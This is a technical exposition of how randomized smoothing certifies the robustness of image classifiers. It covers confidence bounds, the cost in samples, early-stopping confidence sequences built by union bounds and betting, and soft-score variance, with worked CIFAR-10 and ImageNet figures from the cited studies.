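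These percentages count certificates, each of which may be false with probability up to α, so Cohen and colleagues call them approximate. They also derive a correction that gives a lower bound for the whole test set. For 500 images, with α and the correction's error level both at 0.001, it lowers the percentage by about 1.1 points, from 37% to 35.9%. For 10,000 images, it lowers the percentage by about a quarter of a point.

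The ceiling is a multiple of σ, so adding noise raises it without requiring more samples. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) studies the effect on a flat boundary, where the true radius is the distance to the boundary. With σ = 1, the certified radius stops growing at a distance of roughly 4, and images farther away receive a radius that is too small. At a fixed distance of 1, with 100,000 samples, a typical certified radius is 0.38 for σ = 0.1, 0.91 for σ = 0.25 and 0.99 for σ = 0.5, after which it declines slightly, to 0.97 for σ = 2. However, a real network classifies very noisy images badly. On ImageNet, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Raising σ therefore loses some correct answers, including some that were certified at a smaller radius with less noise.

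### How much radius a smaller sample costs

Most images do not reach the ceiling, and for them the loss from a smaller sample is modest. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, put a formula to it. The observed fraction of agreeing copies is approximately normal, with mean p_A and variance p_A(1 − p_A)/n. The lower bound therefore lies, on average, about z standard deviations below p_A, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (3.09 for α = 0.001). Substituting this into the smoothing formula gives

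R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)).

With p_A = 0.95 and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is 0.0069, so the lower bound is about 0.95 − 0.021 = 0.929 and the radius is 1.47σ. With unlimited samples the radius would be 1.64σ, so a hundredth of the standard number of samples certifies about 89% of the true radius. The exact Clopper-Pearson calculation gives 1.44σ, close to the approximation. At 100 samples the gap is larger, as the approximation gives 1.19σ and the exact bound gives 1.01σ.

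Seferis and colleagues then replace Φ⁻¹ with a simple power formula and derive the fraction of the average radius that remains with n samples. It is about 1 − 1.64z/√n if every image has p_A of at least 0.8, and about 1 − 2z/√n if the values of p_A are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. In the first case the fraction is 95% for 10,000 samples, 84% for 1,000 and 49% for 100. The noise level σ cancels, so the relative loss should be about the same at every σ.

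One study measured the average certified radius with different numbers of samples on seven of Cohen and colleagues' trained models, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, using 500 images from each dataset and α = 0.001. For the CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.385 with 10,000 samples, 0.319 with 1,000 and 0.203 with 100. Compared with 10,000 samples, using 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19% across the four CIFAR-10 models, and using 100 reduced it by 45% to 49%. The reductions were larger for the ImageNet models, at 18% to 30% with 1,000 samples and 51% to 56% with 100.

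The paper's abstract reports that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly shrinks the certified radius by about 20%. This is a fair summary of reducing the usual 100,000 samples to about 1,000, because the step from 100,000 to 10,000 loses little on average. But reducing them to 100 shrinks the radius by about half.

The formula for the average assumes that the normal approximation holds, that p_A is not too close to 1, and that certain error terms, which grow with the curvature of Φ⁻¹, are negligible. Seferis and colleagues also treat the coefficient as a constant 1.64 for all p_A above 0.8. By their own expression, it stays between 1.3 and 1.7 for p_A from 0.8 to 0.99 but rises to 2.8 at 0.999 and 5.5 at 0.9999. Their histograms show most images near p_A = 1, where the constant is least accurate. For an image on which every copy agrees, shrinking the sample from 100,000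 to 1,000 reduces the certified radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ, a loss of 35%.

Using fewer samples also lowers certified accuracy, the fraction of images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given value. Assuming again that p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, they bound the loss by z/√n, about 10 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 3 for 10,000. The losses they measured, averaged over radii, stayed below this bound, though they warn that this isn't guaranteed for every model. The loss can be greater at a single large radius. On ImageNet with σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of the images at radius 3.0. With 1,000 samples the largest radius that can be certified is 2.46, so none of those images could be certified at 3.0.

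None of these approximations enters the certificate. A radius computed from 1,000 samples with the Clopper-Pearson bound is as trustworthy as one computed from 100,000, only smaller. The formula predicts how much the radius would grow with more samples, so a tester can stop when the gain is not worth the computation. The procedure that Seferis and colleagues print has one flaw, which is that it picks the class and counts it on the same copies. By the argument above, its error rate may be as high as 0.002 when α is 0.001. A later paper, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), achieves similar savings without assuming an even spread of p_A and extends the method to models that answer questions about images.

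An average over images can mislead in other ways. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) argues that cutting the sample equally for every image reduces the radius by unpredictable amounts, and proposes a sample size that depends on the image, which the next section covers. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that comparisons between models depend strongly on the number of samples. For example, a classifier that always returns "cat" is right for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. With 10,000 samples, each of these receives the maximum radius of 3.20σ, so the average over all test images is 0.32σ. At σ = 2 that is 0.64, more than the 0.513 that the best of the four CIFAR-10 models reached with the same number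 of samples.

### Large radii are a rare-event problem

To certify a radius of r, the lower bound on p_A must reach Φ(r/σ), which means showing that all the other classes together have a probability of at most Φ(−r/σ). That limit is 16% for a radius of σ but only 0.003% for 4σ. If 95 of 100 copies agree, the certified radius is slightly more than σ, so a hundred forward passes may be enough for a radius of that size. A radius of 4σ takes far more samples, because they must show that the other classes are almost never predicted.

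The table below shows how many samples it takes to certify 90% of an image's true radius at α = 0.001, if the number of disagreeing copies is close to its expected value.

| True p_A | True radius | Samples needed for 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2,300 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 7,600 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 34,000 |
| 0.99999 | 4.26σ | 170,000 |

The number of samples needed hardly changes up to a radius of about 2.3σ. In this range many copies disagree, and the loss of radius comes from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Beyond 3σ, the loss comes from having too few disagreeing copies. For an image with p_A = 0.9999, a sample of 1,000 contains no disagreement about 90% of the time. The certified radius is then 2.46σ, the same as for the classifier that always returns "cat". To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs enough samples for disagreements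 to appear, and that number is proportional to 1/(1 − p_A). Here 1 − p_A corresponds to the failure probability p, so the number of samples grows as 1/p, as it always does when direct sampling is used for rare failures.

Certifying a radius often takes fewer samples than estimating p. The radius grows roughly as the square root of log(1/(1 − p_A)), so a crude bound on 1 − p_A is often good enough. At p_A = 0.9999, certifying 90% of the radius requires only an upper bound on 1 − p_A that is within a factor of about four of the true value. Estimating 1 − p_A to within 10% would take about a million samples, thirty times as many as the bound requires.

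### What the standard budget costs in time

Cohen and colleagues report that, with 100,000 samples, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card. They used residual networks with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours for each noise level. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them, which takes about 15 hours.

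Certification time is proportional to the number of samples, n. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the time for this procedure rose from 39 milliseconds to 11.5 seconds as they increased n. At Cohen and colleagues' speed, an ImageNet certificate from 1,000 samples would take a little over a second, including the time for the 100 copies that pick the class.

Using the smoothed classifier without certifying it takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the counts of the two most frequent classes and abstains if they are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 samples. It abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 4% for 1,000 samples and 1% for 10,000. The smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the images on which the procedure abstained with 100 samples, so accuracy was still 65%, compared with 69%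 for 10,000 samples.

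## Tighter intervals and stopping early

CERTIFY can waste forward passes because its confidence bound is slightly too cautious and it uses the same number of noisy copies for every image. A tighter bound certifies a slightly larger radius from the same copies. Stopping early saves many more forward passes, because for most images the answer is clear long before the 100,000th copy.

### An exact version of the Clopper-Pearson bound

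The Clopper-Pearson bound usually errs less often than α allows, because a sample of n copies has only n + 1 possible counts and so only n + 1 possible bounds.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, illustrates this with two copies and α = 0.05. The bound is 0, 0.025 or 0.224, depending on whether none, one or both of the copies agree. If the true probability is 0.1, the bound is too high only when both agree, which happens 1% of the time rather than the allowed 5%. If it is 0.5, the bound is never too high. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the bound cannot exceed 0.933, so it is never too high for an image whose p_A is larger than that. The loss in radius is greatest for these images, because Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as its argument approaches 1.

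The remedy, which goes back to a 1950 idea of the statistician W. L. Stevens, is to add a little randomness. The tester draws one number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and solves

P(Bin(n, q) > k) + W · P(Bin(n, q) = k) = α

for q. With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound for a count of k, and as W approaches 0 it becomes the ordinary bound for k + 1. When all n copies agree, the equation reduces to Wqⁿ = α, so the bound is (α/W)^(1/n). In the example with two copies and a true probability of 0.5, the bound is now too high when both copies agree, which has probability 0.25, and W is below 0.2. Together these have probability 0.05, exactly α.

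Voráček proves that the randomized bound has an error rate of exactly α for every true probability. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other valid interval excludes wrong values more often.

The gain is modest. For 100,000 copies that all agree, randomization raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ when W = 0.5 and to 3.91σ when W = 0.1. The gain almost vanishes when agreement is not close to unanimous, since the bounds for 950 and 951 agreeing copies out of 1,000 differ by only about 0.001.

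Because W is random, two testers with identical counts will report different radii, and a tester who redraws W after disliking its value loses the guarantee. In one out of a thousand unanimous runs, W falls below α and the formula returns a bound of 1, and therefore an infinite radius. The guarantee permits this because the error level allows one false statement in a thousand, but a tester might reasonably prefer to cap the radius.

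### Bounding the runner-up class separately

The two-sided formula can give a larger gain when the remaining probability is spread over several classes. It requires an upper bound on p_B, but the tester doesn't know which class is the runner-up, and on ImageNet it could be any of 999.

*Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) splits α between a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. The procedure tries ten splits and keeps the largest radius. It certified more images than CERTIFY at every radius, and the advantage grew with σ. It still abstains unless the lower bound on p_A exceeds 1/2. The proof covers only a split chosen beforehand, so choosing the best of ten after seeing the counts could raise the error rate to almost twice α.

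The most cautious approach computes an interval for every class, each at level α divided by the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, that level is one in a million. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces this correction by grouping classes. To illustrate the method, suppose the classifier labels 100 noisy copies in a pilot sample, 60 as "cat", 15 as "dog", 12 as "fox" and the other 13 as many different classes.

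1. Set "cat" aside as the top class and "dog" as the runner-up, and put all the other classes into one bucket, which here holds 25 copies.
2. While the bucket holds more copies than the runner-up, take out its most frequent class. Removing "fox" leaves 13, fewer than the 15 of "dog", so the process stops.
3. Draw n new copies and count the four groups: "cat", "dog", "fox" and the rest.
4. Compute a lower bound for "cat" and upper bounds for the other three groups, each at level α/4, and use the largest upper bound as the bound on p_B.

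If 10,000 new copies fall into the groups in the same proportions, they give a radius of about 0.60σ. The true radius is 0.64σ, dividing α among all thousand classes gives 0.58σ, and CERTIFY gives 0.21σ. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the two-sided formula, and only a little from the grouping. When p_A is 0.99 and there is one rival, dividing α reduces the radius by about 0.01σ.

The paper's experiments used 10,000 copies per image and, on ImageNet, typically three to five groups. The method did about as well as the division among all classes at large noise levels and about as well as CERTIFY at small ones, and it beat both at levels in between. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

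Papers disagree on whether the grouping is needed. Voráček uses only two bounds, one on the top class and one on the rival with the highest count. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap* calls this division of α an error and describes a counterexample with a simple multinomial distribution. The objection has merit if the same copies are also used to select the top class, because any of many classes may then get the highest count by luck. If the top class is selected from a separate pilot sample, as in CERTIFY, the two bounds are enough. The true runner-up is then one fixed class, and the highest count among the rivals is at least as large as its count, so the bound computed from the highest count can only be more cautious.

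Voráček compared one-sided and two-sided certification for a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1 and the same error level α. The average certified radius was 0.50 with one-sided certification and 0.61 with two-sided. Dividing α differently between the two bounds made no significant difference.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

Suppose a tester only wants to know whether an image is robust at some fixed radius, and plans to draw 100,000 copies. The first ten may already make it clear that the image isn't robust, and the other 99,990 would be wasted. If 100,000 copies turn out to be slightly too few, the tester can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the whole error level α.

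The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for one sample size chosen in advance. If a tester computes a new bound after every batch and stops at the first satisfactory one, each extra bound adds another chance of a false result. For example, if a tester checks a 95% interval for a normal mean after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value is about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, an error is certain to occur eventually.

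Using a fixed sample size is wasteful for a related reason. A test with fixed α and n does not control the probability of the opposite error, which is rejecting a robust image. In an example of Voráček's, the true probability is 0.5 and the test must decide whether it exceeds 0.4. A thousand samples already reduce the chance of a wrong answer to roughly two in a billion, so another 99,000 are unnecessary.

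A confidence sequence solves the problem of repeated looks. It gives an interval after every copy, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true value. The tester can therefore continue until an interval settles the question.

### A sequence from a union bound

The simplest construction gives each look its own share of the error level α. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the intervals' error probabilities, so the sequence is valid if the shares add up to no more than α.

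Checking the interval after every copy would make it wider. The shares could be α/(t(t + 1)) at copy t, which add up to α, but by copy 65,536 the interval would be more than twice as wide as an ordinary one. The shares must shrink roughly as fast as 1/t for their sum to stay finite, which adds a term of order ln t to the width.

It is better to look only at copies 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and give the look at copy 2^k the share α/(k(k + 1)). These shares also add up to α, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and successive terms cancel. For α = 0.001, the interval is about 1.39 times as wide as an ordinary one at copy 1,024, where the share is α/110, and 1.45 times as wide at copy 65,536. Between looks the tester keeps the last interval, which used at least half of the current copies, so it is at most about √2 times as wide as a fresh one.

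Voráček proves that the width of this sequence after t copies is at most of order

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t).

No valid sequence can do better than this by more than a constant factor, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed fraction will repeatedly differ from the true probability by about √(2p(1 − p) ln ln t / t), however long sampling continues. In his experiments, Voráček checked more often, each time the sample had grown by a tenth, and found that the method was not sensitive to such choices.

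### A sequence from betting

A second construction looks after every copy without dividing α at all. Imagine a bookmaker who believes that each noisy copy is "cat" with probability p, and who pays fair odds for that belief. A stake on "cat" returns 1/p times itself if the copy is "cat", and a stake on "not cat" returns 1/(1 − p) times itself otherwise. A gambler starts with wealth 1, puts a share q of it on "cat" and the rest on "not cat", and does the same with whatever is left before each new copy. The wealth is multiplied by q/p after a "cat" and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after anything else. If the bookmaker is right, the average of this factor is

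p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so no choice of q makes the gambler richer on average. A process with this property is a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, the average wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of having stopped, multiplied by 1/α, is at most 1. At α = 0.001, a gambler who turns 1 into 1,000 has seen strong evidence that the bookmaker's p is wrong. The tester plays this game against every value of p between 0 and 1, and rejects a value as soon as the wealth in its game reaches 1/α. The confidence sequence consists of the values not yet rejected. It excludes the true probability only if the wealth reaches 1/α in the game against that value. That game is fair, so this happens with probability at most α, however many copies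 the tester draws.

If the gambler knew the true probability, the best share to put on "cat" would be that probability itself. This rule, the Kelly criterion, makes the logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible. The gambler doesn't know it, so Voráček uses a running estimate,

q = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1),

where H is the number of "cat" copies among the t seen so far. The added constants keep q away from 0 and 1, so that one surprising copy cannot wipe out the whole wealth.

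The table follows the game against p = 0.5 when every copy is classified as "cat". Rejecting 0.5 and all lower values shows that "cat" is the top class.

| Copy | Share of wealth on "cat" | Wealth after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 7.88 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 180 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 660 |
| 13 | 0.962 | 1,270 |

The wealth passes 1,000 at the thirteenth copy, and the tester can stop there. If the fourth copy is "dog" instead, the wealth falls from 2.50 to 0.63, because the gambler had bet only an eighth of it on "not cat" and that stake doubled. If all later copies are "cat", the wealth passes 1,000 at the nineteenth. The order of the copies doesn't affect the final wealth, so a single "dog" anywhere among those nineteen copies would have left the gambler with the same amount.

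A bolder gambler could bet everything on "cat" every time. If every copy came out "cat", the wealth would double each time and reach 1,024 after ten copies. Ten is also the number of copies the Clopper-Pearson bound needs to exceed 1/2 when the sample size is fixed in advance, and this strategy is the zero-failure test in another form. A single "dog" would leave the gambler with nothing, and the test could then never reject, however many later copies came out "cat".

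Playing infinitely many games takes little computation because the shares do not depend on p. The tester records the bets once and computes the wealth for any p afterwards. The logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of p, so the surviving values form an interval. Two binary searches find its ends.

Being able to stop at any time reduces the certified radius somewhat. After 1,000 unanimous copies, the betting sequence certifies a radius of 2.29σ, compared with 2.46σ for a sample size fixed in advance. After 100,000, the radii are 3.65σ and 3.81σ. The width of the betting sequence depends on ln t rather than ln ln t, so in theory it is worse than the union bound in the long run, but at practical sample sizes it usually does slightly better.

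### Wald's test and the price of a close call

The betting game is related to Wald's sequential probability ratio test, used earlier to derive the lower bound of Dagum and colleagues. When the test compares two fixed values, p and q, its likelihood ratio is exactly the wealth of a gambler who always bets the share q against a bookmaker who believes the value is p. A confidence sequence must estimate q during sampling, so it generally needs more copies than Wald's test, which is optimal for two known values.

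Wald's test therefore shows how many copies a yes-or-no question requires at best. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per copy, and has to reach ln(1/α). To decide whether an image is robust at radius 0.5σ, the tester must find out whether p_A exceeds Φ(0.5), or 0.691. The table gives the approximate average number of copies that Wald's test would take if it knew the true p_A in advance and had an error probability of 0.001 in each direction.

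| True p_A | True radius | Copies needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 87 |
| 0.65 | 0.39σ | 1,750 |
| 0.70 | 0.52σ | 40,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 830 |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 33 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 22 |

A sequential test takes a few dozen copies for an image far from the threshold and tens of thousands for one just above it. Close to the threshold, the number of copies grows as one divided by the square of the distance. The test would normally run forever on an image exactly on the threshold, so the tester has to set a maximum number of copies and abstain when the test reaches it. The guarantee still holds when the tester abstains.

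### Staged and input-specific sampling

Others had used fewer copies by adapting the sample size to the image before Voráček introduced confidence sequences to randomized smoothing. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, a paper mainly about ensembles, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) sample in stages to decide whether an image is robust at a radius fixed in advance. A typical schedule has four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. At each stage the procedure draws new copies and computes a lower bound on p_A at level α/4. If this bound is high enough, it certifies the radius. If an upper bound on p_A is too low to certify the radius, it abstains. Otherwise it goes on to the next stage. The last stage is larger than the usual 100,000 to make up for the stricter error level, so the procedure can still certify essentially the same largest radius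 as CERTIFY.

On a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 and a target radius of 0.25, this staged method used about one-twentieth of the standard number of copies and certified 60.0% of the images. The first stage settled 75.4% of the images, the second 16.0%, the third 5.6%, and the last 3.0%, which took about four-fifths of all the copies. At a target radius of 0.75, or 3σ, the method reduced the number of copies by a factor of only 5.9. Neither 100 nor 1,000 copies can certify a radius of 3σ even if they all agree, so the early stages could only reject images.

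Voráček raises several objections to the staged scheme. It always abstains on images that need more copies than its last stage provides, and dividing α equally among the stages weakens the early ones, where most images are decided. A coarse schedule also wastes copies, since an image that needs slightly more than 10,000 goes on to the last stage and uses 131,100 in total. A finer schedule would waste fewer but leave each stage a smaller share of α.

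*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* still outputs a radius but adapts the sample size to each image. It draws 1,000 pilot copies and computes a two-sided interval for p_A. A precomputed table then gives the smallest sample size that, for any p_A in the interval, should keep the loss of radius relative to 100,000 copies below a chosen limit. The method uses few copies for images near the decision boundary and many for images with a high p_A.

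On an ImageNet network with σ = 1 and a limit of 0.05 on the loss in certified radius, the scheme used about 26,000 copies per image on average and certified 500 images in 250 minutes instead of 962. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image received 26,000 copies. No image's radius fell by more than 0.05, whereas equal allocation reduced some by 0.35. The scheme certified 13.4% of the images at radius 3.5, while equal allocation cannot certify any image at that radius. It certified slightly fewer images at small radii, with 31.8% at radius 1.0 compared with 32.6%.

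The limit on the loss is approximate because its calculation assumes that the observed fraction of agreeing copies equals p_A. A more serious flaw is that the final count includes the pilot copies, which also determined the sample size and the guess at the class. The certificate's Clopper-Pearson bound therefore no longer has exactly the stated error level. Leaving the pilot copies out would restore that level and require at most 1,000 extra passes per image.

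With a confidence sequence, one can draw copies until the interval is narrow enough and still have a guarantee. Voráček tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 99.9% confidence. Reducing the width to 0.02 took an average of 47,215 copies with betting, 49,198 with the union bound and 94,900 with the staged scheme. Reducing it to 0.01 took 199,771, 197,628 and 768,560. Halving the width required about four times as many copies with betting and the union bound, as it does for any method that averages independent copies.

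PROVERO, a verification tool that Baluta and colleagues published in 2021, applies early stopping to the failure probability p rather than to a radius. The user chooses a limit θ and a tolerance η, and the tool decides whether p is at most θ or greater than θ + η. Either answer is acceptable if p lies between the two, so the tool never has to resolve differences smaller than η. This keeps the number of copies finite, but a small η still requires many. Even Wald's test needs about 141,000 copies on average to distinguish 1.1% from 1% with an error probability of 0.001, compared with about 1,800 to distinguish 2% from 1%.

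### How much early stopping saves

Voráček compared the two confidence sequences with the staged scheme on CIFAR-10, using a small residual network with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The task was to decide whether each image was robust at a given radius. He then retrained the network and repeated the experiment. The table gives the average number of copies per image.

| Radius | Network | Staged sampling | Union bound | Betting |
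|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | original | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 0.5 | retrained | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | original | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 1.25 | retrained | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| 2 | original | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| 2 | retrained | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting used 1.2 to 3.7 times fewer copies than staged sampling. The advantage was clearly smaller for the retrained network at every radius, although the two networks differed only in their training run. The average depends on how many images lie near the threshold, which varies between networks. The time per image fell by a smaller factor than the number of copies. For the original network, it fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at radius 0.5 and from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds at radius 2.

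All of these numbers are far below the usual 100,000, mostly because the tester asks only whether the radius is at least 0.5 and can stop once the answer is clear. A search for the largest certifiable radius has no such stopping point, because every further agreeing copy raises the bound. Early stopping therefore saves much less when computing average certified radius or full curves of certified accuracy. A tester can use one confidence sequence to check several radii without dividing α, but has to continue until the hardest one is settled.

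Stopping early helps least at large radii. With a sample size fixed in advance, certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies. The betting sequence needs about 441,000, because its guarantee must hold at every possible stopping point and it has no chance to stop early at this radius. Bets designed for very small failure probabilities would reduce the difference, but they could not bring the number below 218,000, since even a gambler who bets everything on "cat" needs that many copies to reach 1,000.

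A better interval or stopping rule does not change the variance p(1 − p) of the outcome for a single copy, because each forward pass still shows only whether the class changed. Betting also works for outcomes that take any value between 0 and 1, and such outcomes can vary much less from copy to copy.

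## Averaging quantities that vary less

A tester has to average something other than a yes-or-no vote to reduce the variance of a single forward pass. Replacing the vote with a number between 0 and 1, or taking the joint vote of several networks, lowers the variance but changes the classifier being certified. Textbook variance reduction keeps the same classifier and is meant to make the errors of different noisy copies cancel. None of these methods changes the noise distribution.

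### Soft scores

Most networks can turn their logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, usually with the softmax function, which gives class i the value

e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

A soft score is the softmax of the logits divided by a number T, called the temperature. With only the classes "cat" and "dog", the clean photograph with logits 7.1 and 4.3 has a soft score for "cat" of 0.943 at T = 1 and 0.996 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the soft score approaches the vote, which is 1 for the class with the largest logit and 0 for the others.

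Let Z be the soft score of one noisy copy and m its mean. Since Z lies between 0 and 1, Z² is at most Z, so

variance of Z = E[Z²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

Equality holds only if Z² = Z on every copy, so Z must always be 0 or 1. The vote therefore has the largest variance of any quantity between 0 and 1 with the same mean.

The soft score can vary more than the vote when their means differ. Suppose that under noise the gap between the cat and dog logits follows a normal distribution with mean 2.8 and standard deviation 1.2, so that 99% of the copies are labelled "cat". The vote then has variance 0.0097. The soft score at T = 1 has mean 0.907 and a slightly higher variance, 0.0105, because a nearly unanimous vote hardly varies. On hard images, the soft score varies much less than the vote. For a photograph with a mean gap of only 0.3 and the same standard deviation, 60% of copies are labelled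 "cat", and the variance is 0.240 for the vote and 0.055 for the soft score.

### Intervals that use the variance

The Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to counts. Hoeffding's inequality covers independent values anywhere between 0 and 1, but it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, whatever the data look like. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use the empirical Bernstein inequality instead. With probability at least 1 − α, the true mean is no lower than the observed mean minus

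√(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. For the hard photograph with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, this margin is 0.011 for the soft score. Hoeffding's margin is 0.019, and the Clopper-Pearson margin for the vote is about 0.015.

The second term does not depend on the variance, so it still lowers the bound when V is small. Even if all 100,000 copies have a soft score of exactly 1, the bound is 0.99982 and the radius is 3.57σ, less than the 3.81σ that Clopper-Pearson gives for a unanimous vote. With 1,000 copies, the radius is at most 2.10σ, compared with 2.46σ for Clopper-Pearson. A betting bound typically loses less at small n. For soft scores, each copy multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − m), where m is the candidate mean and λ sets the size of the bet.

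Soft scores can reduce the number of copies needed for images in the middle of the range, but they cannot certify a larger radius than a unanimous vote of the same number of copies. Suppose that all n copies have a soft score of 1. A function that equals 0 on a fraction 1 − α^(1/n) of the noise and 1 elsewhere would produce the same data with probability α, so a valid lower bound on the mean score cannot exceed α^(1/n), the bound that a unanimous vote gives.

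### Why the smoothing theorem still holds

Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for votes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives another proof that covers any function h with values between 0 and 1. If ĥ(x) is the average of h(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when x moves by δ.

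The slope of ĥ in a direction u is the average of (u·ε)h(x + ε), divided by σ². Moving weight from a point with a small u·ε to one with a large u·ε increases this average, so among all functions with the same mean, the one with the steepest slope puts all its weight where u·ε is largest. That function is 1 on a half-space and 0 outside it, and its Φ⁻¹(ĥ) changes at a rate of exactly 1/σ.

Under a perturbation of length r, Φ⁻¹ of the top class's mean falls by at most r/σ, and that of any rival rises by at most r/σ. The two cannot meet before

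R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(m_A) − Φ⁻¹(m_B)),

where m_A and m_B are the mean soft scores of the top class and the runner-up. This is the familiar formula with means in place of vote shares. The certificate covers the classifier that returns the class with the highest mean soft score, which may differ from the one that counts votes.

The formula above still allows for the worst case, a yes-or-no function, however little the actual soft score varies. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the example of a soft score that equals 0.55 on every noisy copy. No perturbation can change its mean, so its true radius is infinite, yet the formula certifies a radius of only 0.13σ.

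The distribution of the soft scores can certify a larger radius than their mean alone. Suppose that the soft score for "cat" is 0.6 on 90% of the copies and 0.1 on the rest, which also gives a mean of 0.55. By the smoothing theorem, the soft score still exceeds 0.1 with probability at least Φ(1.28 − r/σ) after a perturbation of length r, so the mean is at least 0.1 + 0.5 Φ(1.28 − r/σ). This bound stays above 1/2 up to r = 0.44σ, more than three times the radius from the mean alone. This kind of certificate needs confidence bounds for many thresholds at once, which reduces the gain.

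### When a tighter interval surrounds a smaller radius

Soft scores usually move the mean closer to the middle of the range, because a copy that the network classifies correctly but without much confidence counts as 0.7 rather than 1. If every copy of the photograph scored 0.7, the variance would be zero, but the certified radius would be only 0.52σ, whereas a unanimous vote on 100,000 copies certifies 3.81σ.

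The next table shows the loss for the easier photograph, whose logit gap has mean 2.8 and standard deviation 1.2. The last column uses 10,000 copies at α = 0.001, with the Clopper-Pearson bound for the vote and the empirical Bernstein bound for the soft scores.

| Quantity averaged | Mean | Standard deviation per copy | Radius with unlimited copies | Radius with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
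| Vote | 0.990 | 0.099 | 2.33σ | 2.22σ |
| Softmax, T = 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 2.18σ | 2.06σ |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 0.968 | 0.089 | 1.86σ | 1.79σ |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.907 | 0.102 | 1.32σ | 1.29σ |

The vote gives the largest radius in every column. For the hard photograph, the soft score at T = 1 needs about two-thirds as many copies as the vote to show that "cat" has more than half of the total, but its radius with unlimited copies is 0.15σ, compared with 0.25σ for the vote.

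The soft score does better when the network has high confidence where it is right and low confidence where it is wrong. Suppose the soft score for "cat" is 0.99 on 45% of the copies and 0.49 on the other 55%, and "dog" gets the rest of the score on each copy. "Cat" loses the vote, but its mean soft score is 0.715, which gives a radius of 0.57σ.

### The trade-off between steadiness and margin

Delattre and colleagues relate the variance to the Lipschitz constant L of the soft score, which is the fastest the score can change as the image changes. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is at most σ²L², whatever the number of pixels. With σ = 0.1 and L = 1, it is at most 0.01. A vote jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the inequality does not bound its variance.

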